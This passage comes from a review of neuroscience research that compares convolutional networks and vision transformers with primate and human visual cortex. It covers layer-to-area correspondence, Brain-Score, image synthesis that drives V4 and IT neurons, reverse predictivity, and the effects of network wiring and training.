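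These averages rise in the right order, but those for V1, V2 and V4 differ by little more than one layer out of eight. They also cover only the 13 per cent of voxels that the network predicted better than chance. Among those voxels, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses fell from 0.51 in V1 to 0.30 in V4 and the lateral occipital complex. Noisier signals in the later areas may explain part of this drop, because Güçlü and van Gerven did not correct the correlations for noise.

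The layer-by-layer scores of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte show the same order in a different way. The table gives τ for AlexNet against the part of early visual cortex that handles the centre of gaze, and against human IT:

| AlexNet layer | Early visual cortex | Human IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
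| 7 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.13 to 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.48 |

AlexNet's match with early visual cortex peaks at layer 2 and its match with IT at layer 7. The last layer, which holds the scores for the thousand ImageNet categories, fits IT much worse than the one before it. A middle stage of HMAX matched early visual cortex better than AlexNet did, reaching 0.22, and a simple computer-vision method that counts edges at different orientations reached 0.21.

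Macaque recordings mostly support a correspondence between the order of a network's layers and the order of visual areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that the earlier half of an object-recognition CNN predicted V4 better than the later half did, and that the later half predicted IT better. In humans, Storrs and colleagues found that the best-fitting mixture of layers for V1 gave more weight to early layers than the mixture for IT did.

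Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, compared an eight-layer CNN with fMRI scans and with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. The order of the network's layers also matched the order of brain activity over time, which progressed from simple visual features to object categories within about the first 200 milliseconds.

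Other results show that the correspondence is loose. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared V1 and V4 with networks trained on many different tasks. V4 usually matched a higher layer than V1, but both areas matched the same layer when the network was untrained or had learned to find edges, solve jigsaws of image pieces or locate vanishing points. Stacking layers therefore does not guarantee that V4 will match a higher layer than V1. For several of the tasks, higher layers also predicted nearly as well as lower ones, so the best layer was only slightly better. Networks with 8 and 201 layers predict IT equally well, so there can be no general rule that a certain layer corresponds to a certain area.

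Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, looked for this order in electroencephalography (EEG), scalp recordings of electrical activity. Ten people had viewed 16,540 training images once or more and 200 test images 80 times each. For every layer of six CNNs and every block of two vision transformers, they fitted a linear model to the signals from 17 electrodes at the back of the head and took the highest correlation at any moment.

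In all six CNNs, an early or middle layer predicted EEG best, between 60 and 150 milliseconds after the image appeared. AlexNet's second pooling layer reached a correlation of 0.654. The deepest layers predicted EEG more weakly throughout the recording, including the later period when IT should be contributing. CORnet-S, a recurrent CNN whose designers named its four stages V1, V2, V4 and IT, showed the same pattern. Its V2 stage predicted EEG best, with a correlation of 0.636, and its IT stage did worse than the earlier ones.

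Baghel and colleagues suggest that training a network to sort images into a fixed set of categories removes information that the brain keeps. Their own controls count against this as the main explanation, because the fit also weakened with depth in a CNN trained without labels and in one trained to match images with captions.

The measurement may explain much of the result. Predictions were most accurate at three electrodes over the occipital lobe, which contains the early visual areas, while IT lies further forward on the underside of the brain. Taking the highest correlation at any moment also favours layers that match the strong early response. The transformers' accuracy fell less with depth, particularly after 200 milliseconds, but their best blocks were also early ones. Their fit also depended on keeping the information from every patch. For one of them, averaging the patches together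 cut the best correlation from 0.66 to 0.47. EEG therefore probably carries much information about where things are in the image, which the deep layers of a CNN have largely lost through pooling. These results don't contradict the electrode recordings from inside IT, but they do mean that not every recording method reveals the layer order.

### Brain-Score

Studies that use different animals, images and corrections are hard to compare. In 2018 Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced Brain-Score, a public benchmark that puts every model through the same tests. Its original score averaged how well a model predicts V4, how well it predicts IT, and how closely its pattern of mistakes on individual images matches that of people. The platform later added V1 and V2. Researchers can use it to rank any image-recognition model, including those not designed as models of the brain. According to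 Baghel and colleagues, the first results showed that higher accuracy on ImageNet does not necessarily make a network more brain-like, and scores for the most accurate networks later levelled off.

Brain-Score uses the best-matching layer for each area, so it does not measure whether those layers come in the same order as the areas. A network whose tenth layer best predicted V4 and whose eighth best predicted IT could still score well. Networks can also differ in other ways that prediction accuracy does not measure. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI data from eight people and found networks with nearly identical accuracy that captured different parts of the brain's response pattern.

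### Designing images that drive neurons

A harder test is to use the model to change what neurons do. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in 2019 in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*. They fitted a CNN's units to sites in V4 of macaques and then ran gradient descent on the picture instead of the weights. Starting from a random image x, the software repeatedly changed each pixel in the direction that raised the predicted response ŷ:

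x ← x + η · ∂ŷ/∂x.

The resulting images look like abstract textures. When the researchers showed them to the monkeys, the chosen site typically responded at a rate about 40 per cent above the highest that natural images had produced. The team also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, and partly succeeded, even for sites whose receptive fields overlapped. The images are very different from the photographs the team used to fit the model, so these results are better evidence for it than another correct prediction about photographs would be.

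Strong responses alone are easier to obtain. In the same year, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used an algorithm that generated new images from those that had made an IT neuron fire most, without any model of that neuron. The final images drove many neurons harder than natural pictures did. The CNN in the V4 experiment added the ability to predict which image would raise the response at one site and spare others.

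### How large a network does V4 need?

The CNNs in these studies have millions of weights, which makes them almost as hard to understand as the neurons they predict. Cowley, Stan, Pillow and Smith addressed this problem in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They recorded from V4 neurons in macaques viewing natural images and trained large models to predict the responses. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* reports that these models outperformed competing ones by more than 30 per cent. The team then removed redundant parts of the models and compressed the rest.

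According to WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, the model was cut from 60 million variables to about 10,000 and performed nearly as well. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory puts the reduction at about a thousandfold, so the two figures may measure different things. By either figure, predicting how a V4 neuron responds to a still image takes only a tiny part of a large network. Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision* quotes Smith as saying that "we don't need massive, complicated networks" to understand individual neurons.

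The method still used the large models, because it produced the small ones by compressing them. A V4 neuron also performs only a small part of object recognition, so the result does not mean that 10,000 variables would be enough to identify a thousand kinds of object.

The small models are simple enough to inspect. They all first break an image into simple features such as edges and colours, then combine these in different ways to give each neuron its own preference. Some of the modelled neurons prefer strong edges and many curves, as in a display of fruit. Others respond to small dots. Cowley suggests that dot detectors could help primates find eyes, which they look at a great deal. The models show what these neurons respond to, but a behavioural experiment would be needed to test whether monkeys use them to find eyes.

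## Does good prediction mean that networks and brains compute alike?

A network can predict a neuron's responses without computing them as the brain does, because linear encoding can choose from many weighted sums of the network's features, one of which may happen to fit. Harder tests suggest that current networks share part of the code in inferior temporal (IT) cortex but also rely on features that IT does not appear to use.

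### Has the match with IT stopped improving?

In 2014 the networks that named objects best also predicted IT best, which gave neuroscientists hope that better engineering would keep producing better models of the brain. The link then weakened. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* compared eight networks, from AlexNet to the later and more accurate Xception. It replaced the usual weighted sum with a small neural network that could fit nonlinear relationships. This raised the scores considerably, but the advances from AlexNet to Xception still did not improve predictions of neurons.

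According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, the match is now getting worse in some tests. On Brain-Score's IT test, which uses the same recordings as Yamins and colleagues' 2014 study, the best scores at each level of accuracy rose until networks labelled about 70 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, then fell as accuracy kept rising. The network at the peak, a recurrent CNN, explained roughly half of the neural variance. Yamins and colleagues' network had already come close to that in 2014, so a decade of engineering added little by this measure, although the two procedures differ in detail.

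Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score, often without saying how they trained it, so Linsley and colleagues also tested hundreds of networks from a public library that implements a decade of designs in a uniform way. The neural data came from monkeys that looked at different places in natural photographs while electrodes recorded from posterior IT. This produced a heatmap for each photograph showing which parts drove the neurons.

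The team measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts a correct label for any object in a picture, and compared the networks with five people who had labelled 80 per cent of its test images. Scores for 111 networks (30 per cent) fell within the human range, and four networks scored above it. The fit to IT improved with accuracy up to TResNet, a CNN designed to run fast on graphics processors, and then declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network with superhuman accuracy, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

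The remaining benchmark compares which parts of a picture matter to people and to networks. In the online game ClickMe, players highlight the parts of a photograph that would help a computer "student" recognise the object. The resulting maps agree closely across players. The network's map is the gradient of its decision with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the answer most. Linsley and colleagues correlated the two maps for each image. The best match came from a version of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, trained to resist adversarial changes. It captured about half of the variance in the human maps. The match dropped sharply among more accurate networks, which the team says had begun to use background textures, overall image statistics and even written labels.

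The two kinds of map measure slightly different things, since people mark what they believe is useful and a gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes. This difference could lower every network's score, but it does not easily explain why the score rises with accuracy and then falls.

Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices that might explain the decline. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and larger training sets were associated with a better fit to IT. Among the more accurate ones, they found no factor associated with a better fit, though they examined the number of layers and weights, the training data, and whether the network was a CNN or a vision transformer. They concluded that networks reach superhuman accuracy through strategies unrelated to those of primate vision, but failing to find a significant factor is fairly weak support for so broad a claim.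 Their training experiment, which added a penalty to the loss whenever a network's map differed from the human one, is more informative. The resulting networks predicted IT significantly better, so the same kind of network can become more like the brain if its training rewards it for using the features that people use.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*. They trained more than 600 networks, varying network size and training set size, and measured how well each matched neural responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT, as well as human behaviour. As the networks grew, the match with neural responses levelled off, while the match with behaviour kept improving. CNNs and transformers showed the same pattern.

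Gokce and Schrimpf found that the prediction of IT responses levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it declined. The public networks that Linsley and colleagues tested differ in many ways besides accuracy, so some feature of recent training methods may have caused the decline. The plateau is the safer conclusion, but even so, about half of the repeatable variance in IT remains unexplained.

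Most of these recordings come from monkeys that passively look at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with 155 IT sites in one macaque and 109 in another. The animals saw the same 1,320 images while viewing passively and while doing a task that required them to tell objects apart. The researchers expected a better match during the task, because the networks had learned object recognition, but the match was worse. Scores from passive viewing may therefore overstate how well networks model IT in an animal that is performing a visual task.

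### Do networks make the same mistakes as primates?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still see differently. Suppose each gets 90 per cent of dog photographs right, but one fails on dogs seen from behind and the other on dogs in long grass. Comparing their accuracy on each image would reveal this difference, which is lost when accuracy is averaged for each kind of object.

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) compared the errors of CNNs and primates, both on pairs of objects and on individual images. They collected more than a million choices from 1,472 people and five macaques, who saw 2,400 images of 24 objects and had to pick which of two objects each image showed. CNNs trained on ImageNet confused the same pairs of objects as the primates did, but none of the CNNs they tested matched the primates' pattern of errors on individual images. Simple properties of the images did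 not explain this mismatch, which remained after simple changes to the networks.

Later studies often use error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Two observers who are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of images if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 91 per cent, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

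Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) used this measure to compare 52 networks with 90 people on distorted or stylised pictures. The best networks were as accurate as people on most of the picture sets. Their errors still differed from human errors, and most networks shared mistakes with one another even when they were trained in quite different ways. Networks with much larger training sets often made more human-like errors.

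The behavioral gap on single images has narrowed since 2018, and Gokce and Schrimpf's result suggests that it will keep narrowing with scale. Yet the larger networks predict IT no better than smaller ones. Evidently, a network can behave more like a person without its units becoming more like IT neurons, and vice versa.

### Can the brain predict the network?

Neural predictivity is measured in one direction, from network to brain, so a network's score does not fall if it has features that the brain lacks. Suppose IT neurons represent an object's outline and colour, and a network's units represent outline, colour and the fine grain of the background. Weighted sums of the units can reproduce every neuron, so the network scores perfectly. Predicting the units from weighted sums of the neurons would work for outline and colour but fail for grain.

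Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested this in *Reverse Predictivity*. They recorded from IT in macaques and used ridge regression to predict each network unit's responses from those of the neurons. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), which accompanied the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, the main image set had 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, faces, chairs and planes, on natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 showed the same objects in altered styles, including outlines and drawings.

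Networks that explained about 50 per cent of the variance in IT responses often contained many units whose responses could not be predicted from IT activity. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, they got similar scores in both directions.

Electrodes sample only a few hundred sites in IT, so some network units might look unpredictable just because the electrodes missed the corresponding neurons. The comparison between monkeys helps test this explanation. If small samples were the whole problem, one monkey's sites should also have predicted the other's poorly. This control is imperfect because a network layer has far more units than an electrode array has sites, but it makes a real difference between the network's features and IT's the more likely explanation.

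In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar compared recordings from 288 IT sites with the choices of monkeys and 80 people in 45 tasks that each involved telling two objects apart. In AlexNet, two later CNNs and a vision transformer, the tenth of units with the highest explained variance also predicted people's and monkeys' accuracy better than the tenth with the lowest.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* examined 162 models and measured how much each one's features recur in the others. Models with more of these shared features also predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. The overlap between networks and IT therefore seems to lie mostly in features that many networks learn, whatever their design.

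Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, found in August 2026 that training can reduce the asymmetry. They worked on representational geometry, which here means how a layer's activity spreads over independent directions of variation. If those directions run from the one with the most variance to the one with the least, the variance of direction i falls roughly as

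λᵢ ∝ i^(−α).

The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first when α = 1, but only about a thirtieth when α = 1.5, so a few directions then hold most of the variance. Kostousov and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without labels on a subset of ImageNet and added a penalty that pushed α in one layer towards a chosen value. They then compared that layer with 168 IT sites.

Reverse predictivity rose from 12 per cent in the ordinary network to 29 per cent in the networks with the highest α, while forward predictivity fell. Kostousov and colleagues call the forward loss modest. Their combined score, 2FR / (F + R), where F and R are the forward and reverse figures, rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. If the formula holds for their averages, however, F would be only about 33 per cent when R is 29 and the combined score is 31. That is well below the 50 per cent that good models usually reach.

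The meaning of the gain is also uncertain. Earlier work had found α to be about 1 in visual cortex, but the combined score kept improving as α rose past that value and the layer used fewer and fewer effective dimensions. A network can apparently raise its reverse score by becoming simpler and dropping features that cannot be predicted from brain activity, even as its geometry becomes less like the brain's. The experiment covers one kind of network, one layer and one set of recordings.

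### Telling apart models with the same score

Storrs and colleagues compared nine CNNs and found that very different networks can fit human IT equally well. The problem has since grown. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, note that in recent surveys, hundreds of models score within a correlation of 0.1 of one another for high-level visual cortex. Ordinary photographs cannot separate such models, so researchers have begun to make images that can.

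Experimenters use the models to design a controversial stimulus, an image the models disagree about. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all read normal digits almost perfectly, so the results cannot favour any model. An ambiguous shape that one model reads as a 3 and another as a 7 can distinguish between them, because a person's answer will match at most one.

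Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte tried this in 2020 with digits and with small photographs of objects. In both cases, the model that best predicted human judgements had learned something about the distribution of the images as well as how to label them. Purely discriminative networks, such as the standard supervised CNN, learn only to map images to labels, and they did worse. No model fully explained the human judgements.

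Prince and colleagues applied a similar idea to single recording sites. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist adversarial changes, using electrodes in face-selective patches of IT in two macaques. They fitted both networks to each site's responses to 800 photographs. For many sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

They then used each network to control the neurons. For each of the five most reliable sites, they made 11 versions of each of ten photographs, altered in steps that the network predicted would lower, hold or raise the response. The monkeys saw the pictures the next day. In one monkey, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In the other monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The adversarially trained network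 seemed to work by altering the contours of faces, and the ordinary one by altering textures such as hair and fur. When the team made images that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it, only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

That pilot compared two networks. In October 2026 the group published a larger comparison of leading models, described in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). Each set of images was designed to drive a neuron at 11 firing rates, some within its normal range and some far beyond it. Models that had predicted brain activity equally well differed in how well they could produce these rates. This test is stricter than the 2019 V4 experiment, which mainly sought the strongest possible response,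 because the neuron's response has to match the model's prediction at every target rate.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, list three surprising results from comparing models. Models that predicted neurons' responses well did not always control them well. Models that failed at control tended to add fine, high-frequency detail to their images, which affected the neurons less. Some models that could not drive neurons with their own images could still predict which of the other models' images would drive them.

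Wang and colleagues explain all three with a simple regression. Take a neuron that responds only to an object's outline, y = x₁, and a network that also has a unit x₂ for fine texture. In natural photographs the outline unit has a variance of 1, and the texture unit varies independently with a variance of only 0.01. Suppose noise in the recordings leads the fit to

ŷ = x₁ + 2x₂.

The mistaken weight on x₂ barely lowers accuracy on new photographs, where r² is 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.01), or 0.96. However, when the software raises the predicted response by 5 with the smallest change in the features, it changes them in proportion to their weights, adding 1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. The neuron's response rises by only 1. If an image made with another model raises x₁ alone, the faulty sum still predicts the response correctly.

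Photographs vary little in fine detail, so they leave the weights on fine-detail features poorly constrained. Wang and colleagues predict that the error will depend on the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons. A model can therefore fail at control because of how researchers fitted it to the neuron, even if the network contains the right features. The difference between the two ResNet-50s is still informative, since both were fitted in the same way with the same photographs.

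### The argument over explanation

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argued that good prediction doesn't establish a shared mechanism. They pointed out that benchmarks such as Brain-Score mostly use images that researchers did not vary to test a hypothesis. Many properties occur together in natural images. A zebra has both a characteristic shape and stripes, so a network that responds to stripes can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. Critics often compare this to a digital clock, which predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands almost perfectly although the two work on different principles.

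Bowers and colleagues proposed judging models on controlled psychology experiments, which change one property at a time. They reviewed many findings from these experiments, including how people use shape and group parts into wholes, and concluded that the networks account for almost none of them.

Flexible fitting makes it even harder to infer from good prediction that networks and brains compute alike. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* examined brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places. Many networks contain units with the same preferences. The researchers fitted one model to each region using only these selective units and another using only the remaining units. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the region's responses. Accurate prediction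 of a face region's responses is therefore no evidence that the network processes faces with specialised units, as the brain seems to.

Several model builders replied in the same journal. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues objected that Bowers and colleagues offered no better model, and that separate theories for separate phenomena would fragment the field. They wanted to add more human experiments to public benchmarks so that every model would be tested on all of them. Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied that a network is one of many hypotheses that can be expressed in the same language, and that the failure of one network is a reason to build a better one. They added that only a model that takes real images as input can make predictions for both natural scenes and laboratory displays.

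These replies give good reasons to keep using networks, but they don't answer the objection to natural images. Experiments that synthesise images go further towards answering it. They are the controlled manipulations that Bowers and colleagues asked for, and models have had mixed results in them. Some models can drive neurons in V4 and IT with pictures unlike any photograph, while others with the same scores cannot. The successful models would find this hard to do if their match to the brain came entirely from properties that happen to occur together.

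Another response has been to make the scoring stricter. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should pass only if its behaviour and internal activity differ from an animal's no more than one animal's differ from another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) similarly restricts the fitting step to the kinds of mapping needed to predict one animal's responses from another's, rather than allowing any weighted sum. These mappings match the same area across animals and still distinguish different areas, which ordinary linear encoding did poorly: under it, V4 had predicted IT about as well as the networks did. The study found no necessary trade-off between predicting the brain well and identifying the right mechanism. Its results favoured topographic networks, in which units have positions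 on a simulated sheet of cortex and neighbours learn similar preferences.

In 2026 the dispute spread to foundation models, a newer kind of large network that can serve many purposes. Several groups are training them directly on recordings from human or mouse brains. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach, and Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models that year. On 11 November the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether predicting brain activity successfully will help to explain it, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

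An essay in The Transmitter compares the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse with AlphaFold. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical pulse of a nerve cell with four variables, and their equations both predicted its shape and explained it by the flow of sodium and potassium. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but gives scientists no comparable explanation to reason with. The compact V4 models are an attempt to move from accurate prediction alone to prediction with an explanation.

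In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) discussed a possible reason why networks predict the brain at all. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations, because a dense enough sample of the world is compatible with only one. Mineault treats convergence as the default and asks where brains and networks depart from it. If the hypothesis is even roughly right, any capable learner that has seen enough of the same world would match IT well, so we can learn little from a good match about the steps by which the learner turns an image into an answer.

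## Does the resemblance come from the wiring or from the training?

Both the wiring and the training contribute. CNNs with random weights already predict many brain responses to images, most reliably in early visual areas, and training improves the match, most clearly in later ones. How much each contributes affects what a match with the brain can explain. If the wiring alone produced brain-like responses, the resemblance would come from the local filters and pooling that engineers took from the visual cortex, whereas if only trained networks produced them, it would come from the task and the images, and a network with quite different wiring could acquire it too.

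### Networks that have learned nothing

The simplest way to isolate the effect of the wiring is to compare the brain with an untrained network, which still has its random starting weights. Truzzi and Cusack (2020) did this with AlexNet in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled* and found that an untrained version could rival trained ones in resembling the brain.

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner ran a much larger test, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 as *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. They built dozens of untrained networks, including CNNs, transformers and fully connected networks, and used linear encoding to predict recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people. They varied spatial compression, which uses pooling to shrink each feature map, and feature expansion, which adds more maps. A layer with 64 maps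 of 56×56 units and a layer with 4,096 maps of 7×7 units both have 200,704 units, but the first describes 3,136 small regions with 64 features each, and the second describes 49 large regions with 4,096 features each.

CNNs that combined compression with expansion predicted the brain best. Widening transformers, fully connected networks, or CNNs with key components removed helped relatively little. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the best untrained CNNs came close to classic networks trained on labelled photographs.

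These networks were untrained, but a linear encoding model with thousands of features to choose from can produce much of the resemblance by itself. The other architectures went through the same fitting and gained little from extra width, so a large supply of features can't be the whole explanation.

### Why random filters can work

A random filter followed by pooling is already selective. Suppose a layer applies a filter w to an image x, squares the outputs y and averages them over the whole image. (Squaring stands in for rectification because it makes the mathematics simpler.) If the image wraps around at its edges, then

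average of y² ∝ Σ_f |W(f)|² · |X(f)|²,

where X(f) is the strength of stripes of fineness f in the image and W(f) is the filter's response to them. Take three weights picked arbitrarily, 0.6, −1.0 and 0.7. For patterns of equal strength, the pooled output is 0.09 for uniform brightness, 1.01 for stripes that repeat every four pixels and 5.29 for stripes that repeat every two. Nobody designed this filter, yet it prefers fine stripes and nearly ignores plain surfaces. The average is also the same wherever the stripes fall, much as a complex cell in V1 tolerates shifts. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2011 that convolution and pooling can produce this combination of selectivity and tolerance with random weights.

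Units with different random weights respond most strongly to different patterns, so a very wide layer contains detectors for many patterns, and linear encoding can pick out the useful ones. Width helps a fully connected network much less because each random unit mixes pixels from all over the image. A wide layer of these units in effect compares whole images pixel by pixel, so moving an object slightly changes the result a great deal. A CNN with pooling compares small patches of one image with small patches of another, wherever they are.

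A convolutional layer filters the image in space and mixes the resulting channels (also called feature maps). Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) argue in *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* that the filtering can stay fixed, in which case learning would matter mainly for the mixing.

### Where untrained networks fall short

ScienceBlog reports that the best untrained CNNs were far worse than a trained AlexNet at sorting photographs from Places365, a dataset with 365 scene categories. The visual cortex has to support recognition, so a network that predicts neurons well but recognises little must lack something the cortex has. This lack evidently doesn't lower linear encoding scores much.

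The advantage of wiring also seems to fade along the ventral stream. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) concluded that sufficiently complex random-weight CNNs predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late visual cortex. In V1 they matched trained CNNs, and networks that used rectification with average or maximum pooling did better than those with other nonlinearities. Kazemian and colleagues' result was more favourable to untrained networks, perhaps partly because they set out to increase network width.

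Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used an evolutionary algorithm to search for CNN designs that match the brain. The winning designs, still with random weights, matched it better than networks trained to classify images, both in regression and in representational similarity analysis. But the search used brain data to choose among designs, so it was a form of training applied to the wiring. The result shows that some designs can match the brain well without trained weights, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary CNN designs do.

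### What training adds

Storrs and colleagues found that nine CNNs predicted human IT equally well after training. They also tested the same networks with random weights, and the trained versions explained 57 per cent more of the explainable variance in IT. Each network was compared with an untrained version of itself, so the difference must come from learning.

The learning does not have to involve labels. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, tested deeper networks than the unlabelled models of 2014, with newer self-supervised methods. The best of these were contrastive. The software makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give the copies similar outputs and other pictures different ones. A typical loss is

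L = −ln[exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))],

where s₊ is the similarity between the two copies, each s₋ is the similarity to another picture, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. With s₊ = 0.8, two other pictures at 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.09. If the copies were no more alike than the other pictures, it would be 1.10. Networks trained in this way predicted several areas of the ventral stream as well as supervised networks did, or better. This made them more plausible as models of development, because infants see a great deal before anyone names it for them.

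Wiring and training can also interact. Mice have much less sharp vision than primates, and *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* reports that shallow networks with contrastive training on images only 64 pixels wide matched mouse visual cortex best. Deep, supervised networks trained on sharper images, the approach used for primates, did worse.

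Ready-made networks usually differ in size, training and images all at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these factors. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) therefore trained eight versions of DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised vision transformer, from scratch, varying one factor at a time. They compared these models with fMRI scans of eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of four, all looking at photographs.

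Training had the largest effect. The average correlation between predicted and recorded fMRI responses rose from 0.03 in the untrained network to 0.09 in the trained one, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The score reached half its final value after about 2 per cent of the training, or about 800 million images. The network matched V1 and V2 early on but needed much more training to match prefrontal areas.

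Network size mattered less, with an increase from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raising the average correlation from 0.096 to 0.107, mostly in higher areas. To test whether the type of image mattered, the team trained three copies of a 300-million-weight network on 10 million images each, using everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more brain-like, probably because edges and textures occur in all kinds of images, but the one trained on everyday photographs matched best across most of the brain, including V1.

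In the untrained transformer, the deepest layers best predicted the earliest brain responses, the reverse of the usual order. The usual order appeared only with training, and very quickly. Stacking layers is therefore not enough to reproduce the brain's sequence, at least in a transformer.

Raugel and colleagues also found that the areas the network matched last are those that expand most between infancy and adulthood. The correlation was 0.88 for expansion and 0.77 for cortical thickness. They suggest that such networks could model the stages of visual development. The evidence for this is weak because all these properties change together from V1 towards the front of the brain, so the correlations may reflect a single gradient. All the people scanned were also adults. The study covers only transformers, which lack a CNN's built-in locality, so a CNN's resemblance to the brain probably depends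 less on training than these results suggest.

### Does the learning rule matter?

Backpropagation is a doubtful model of how the brain learns. It needs every backward connection to have the same weight as the matching forward one, and nobody knows how neurons could arrange that. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared it with three alternatives in the same small CNN:

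- Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights.
- Predictive coding has each layer predict the activity of the layer below and learns from the mismatch.
- Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed.

Each network learned from 8,000 pictures, 32 pixels wide, in ten categories. With predictive coding and STDP, backpropagation still trained the final classifier. Leutenegger then used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with fMRI scans of three people who had seen 720 photographs of objects. The networks received these photographs at 224 pixels. The brain columns show the correlation between the network's distances and the brain's:

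| Learning rule | Accuracy on the ten categories | V1 | Lateral occipital complex | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10.0% | 0.053 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Lower bound of noise ceiling | | 0.051 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

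The untrained network seemed to model V1 best. Training seemed to help only in the lateral occipital complex, and the trained networks did not differ significantly from one another there. In IT, the data were too noisy to distinguish any of the five networks from the others.

The V1 result did not hold up at the training resolution of 32 pixels. In August, in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger showed that the untrained network's lead over backpropagation was 0.030 at 224 pixels but disappeared at 32. The lead remained when he shrank the photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so fine detail did not cause it. He also found that each photograph's average brightness alone matched V1 as well as the untrained network did, with a correlation of 0.054.

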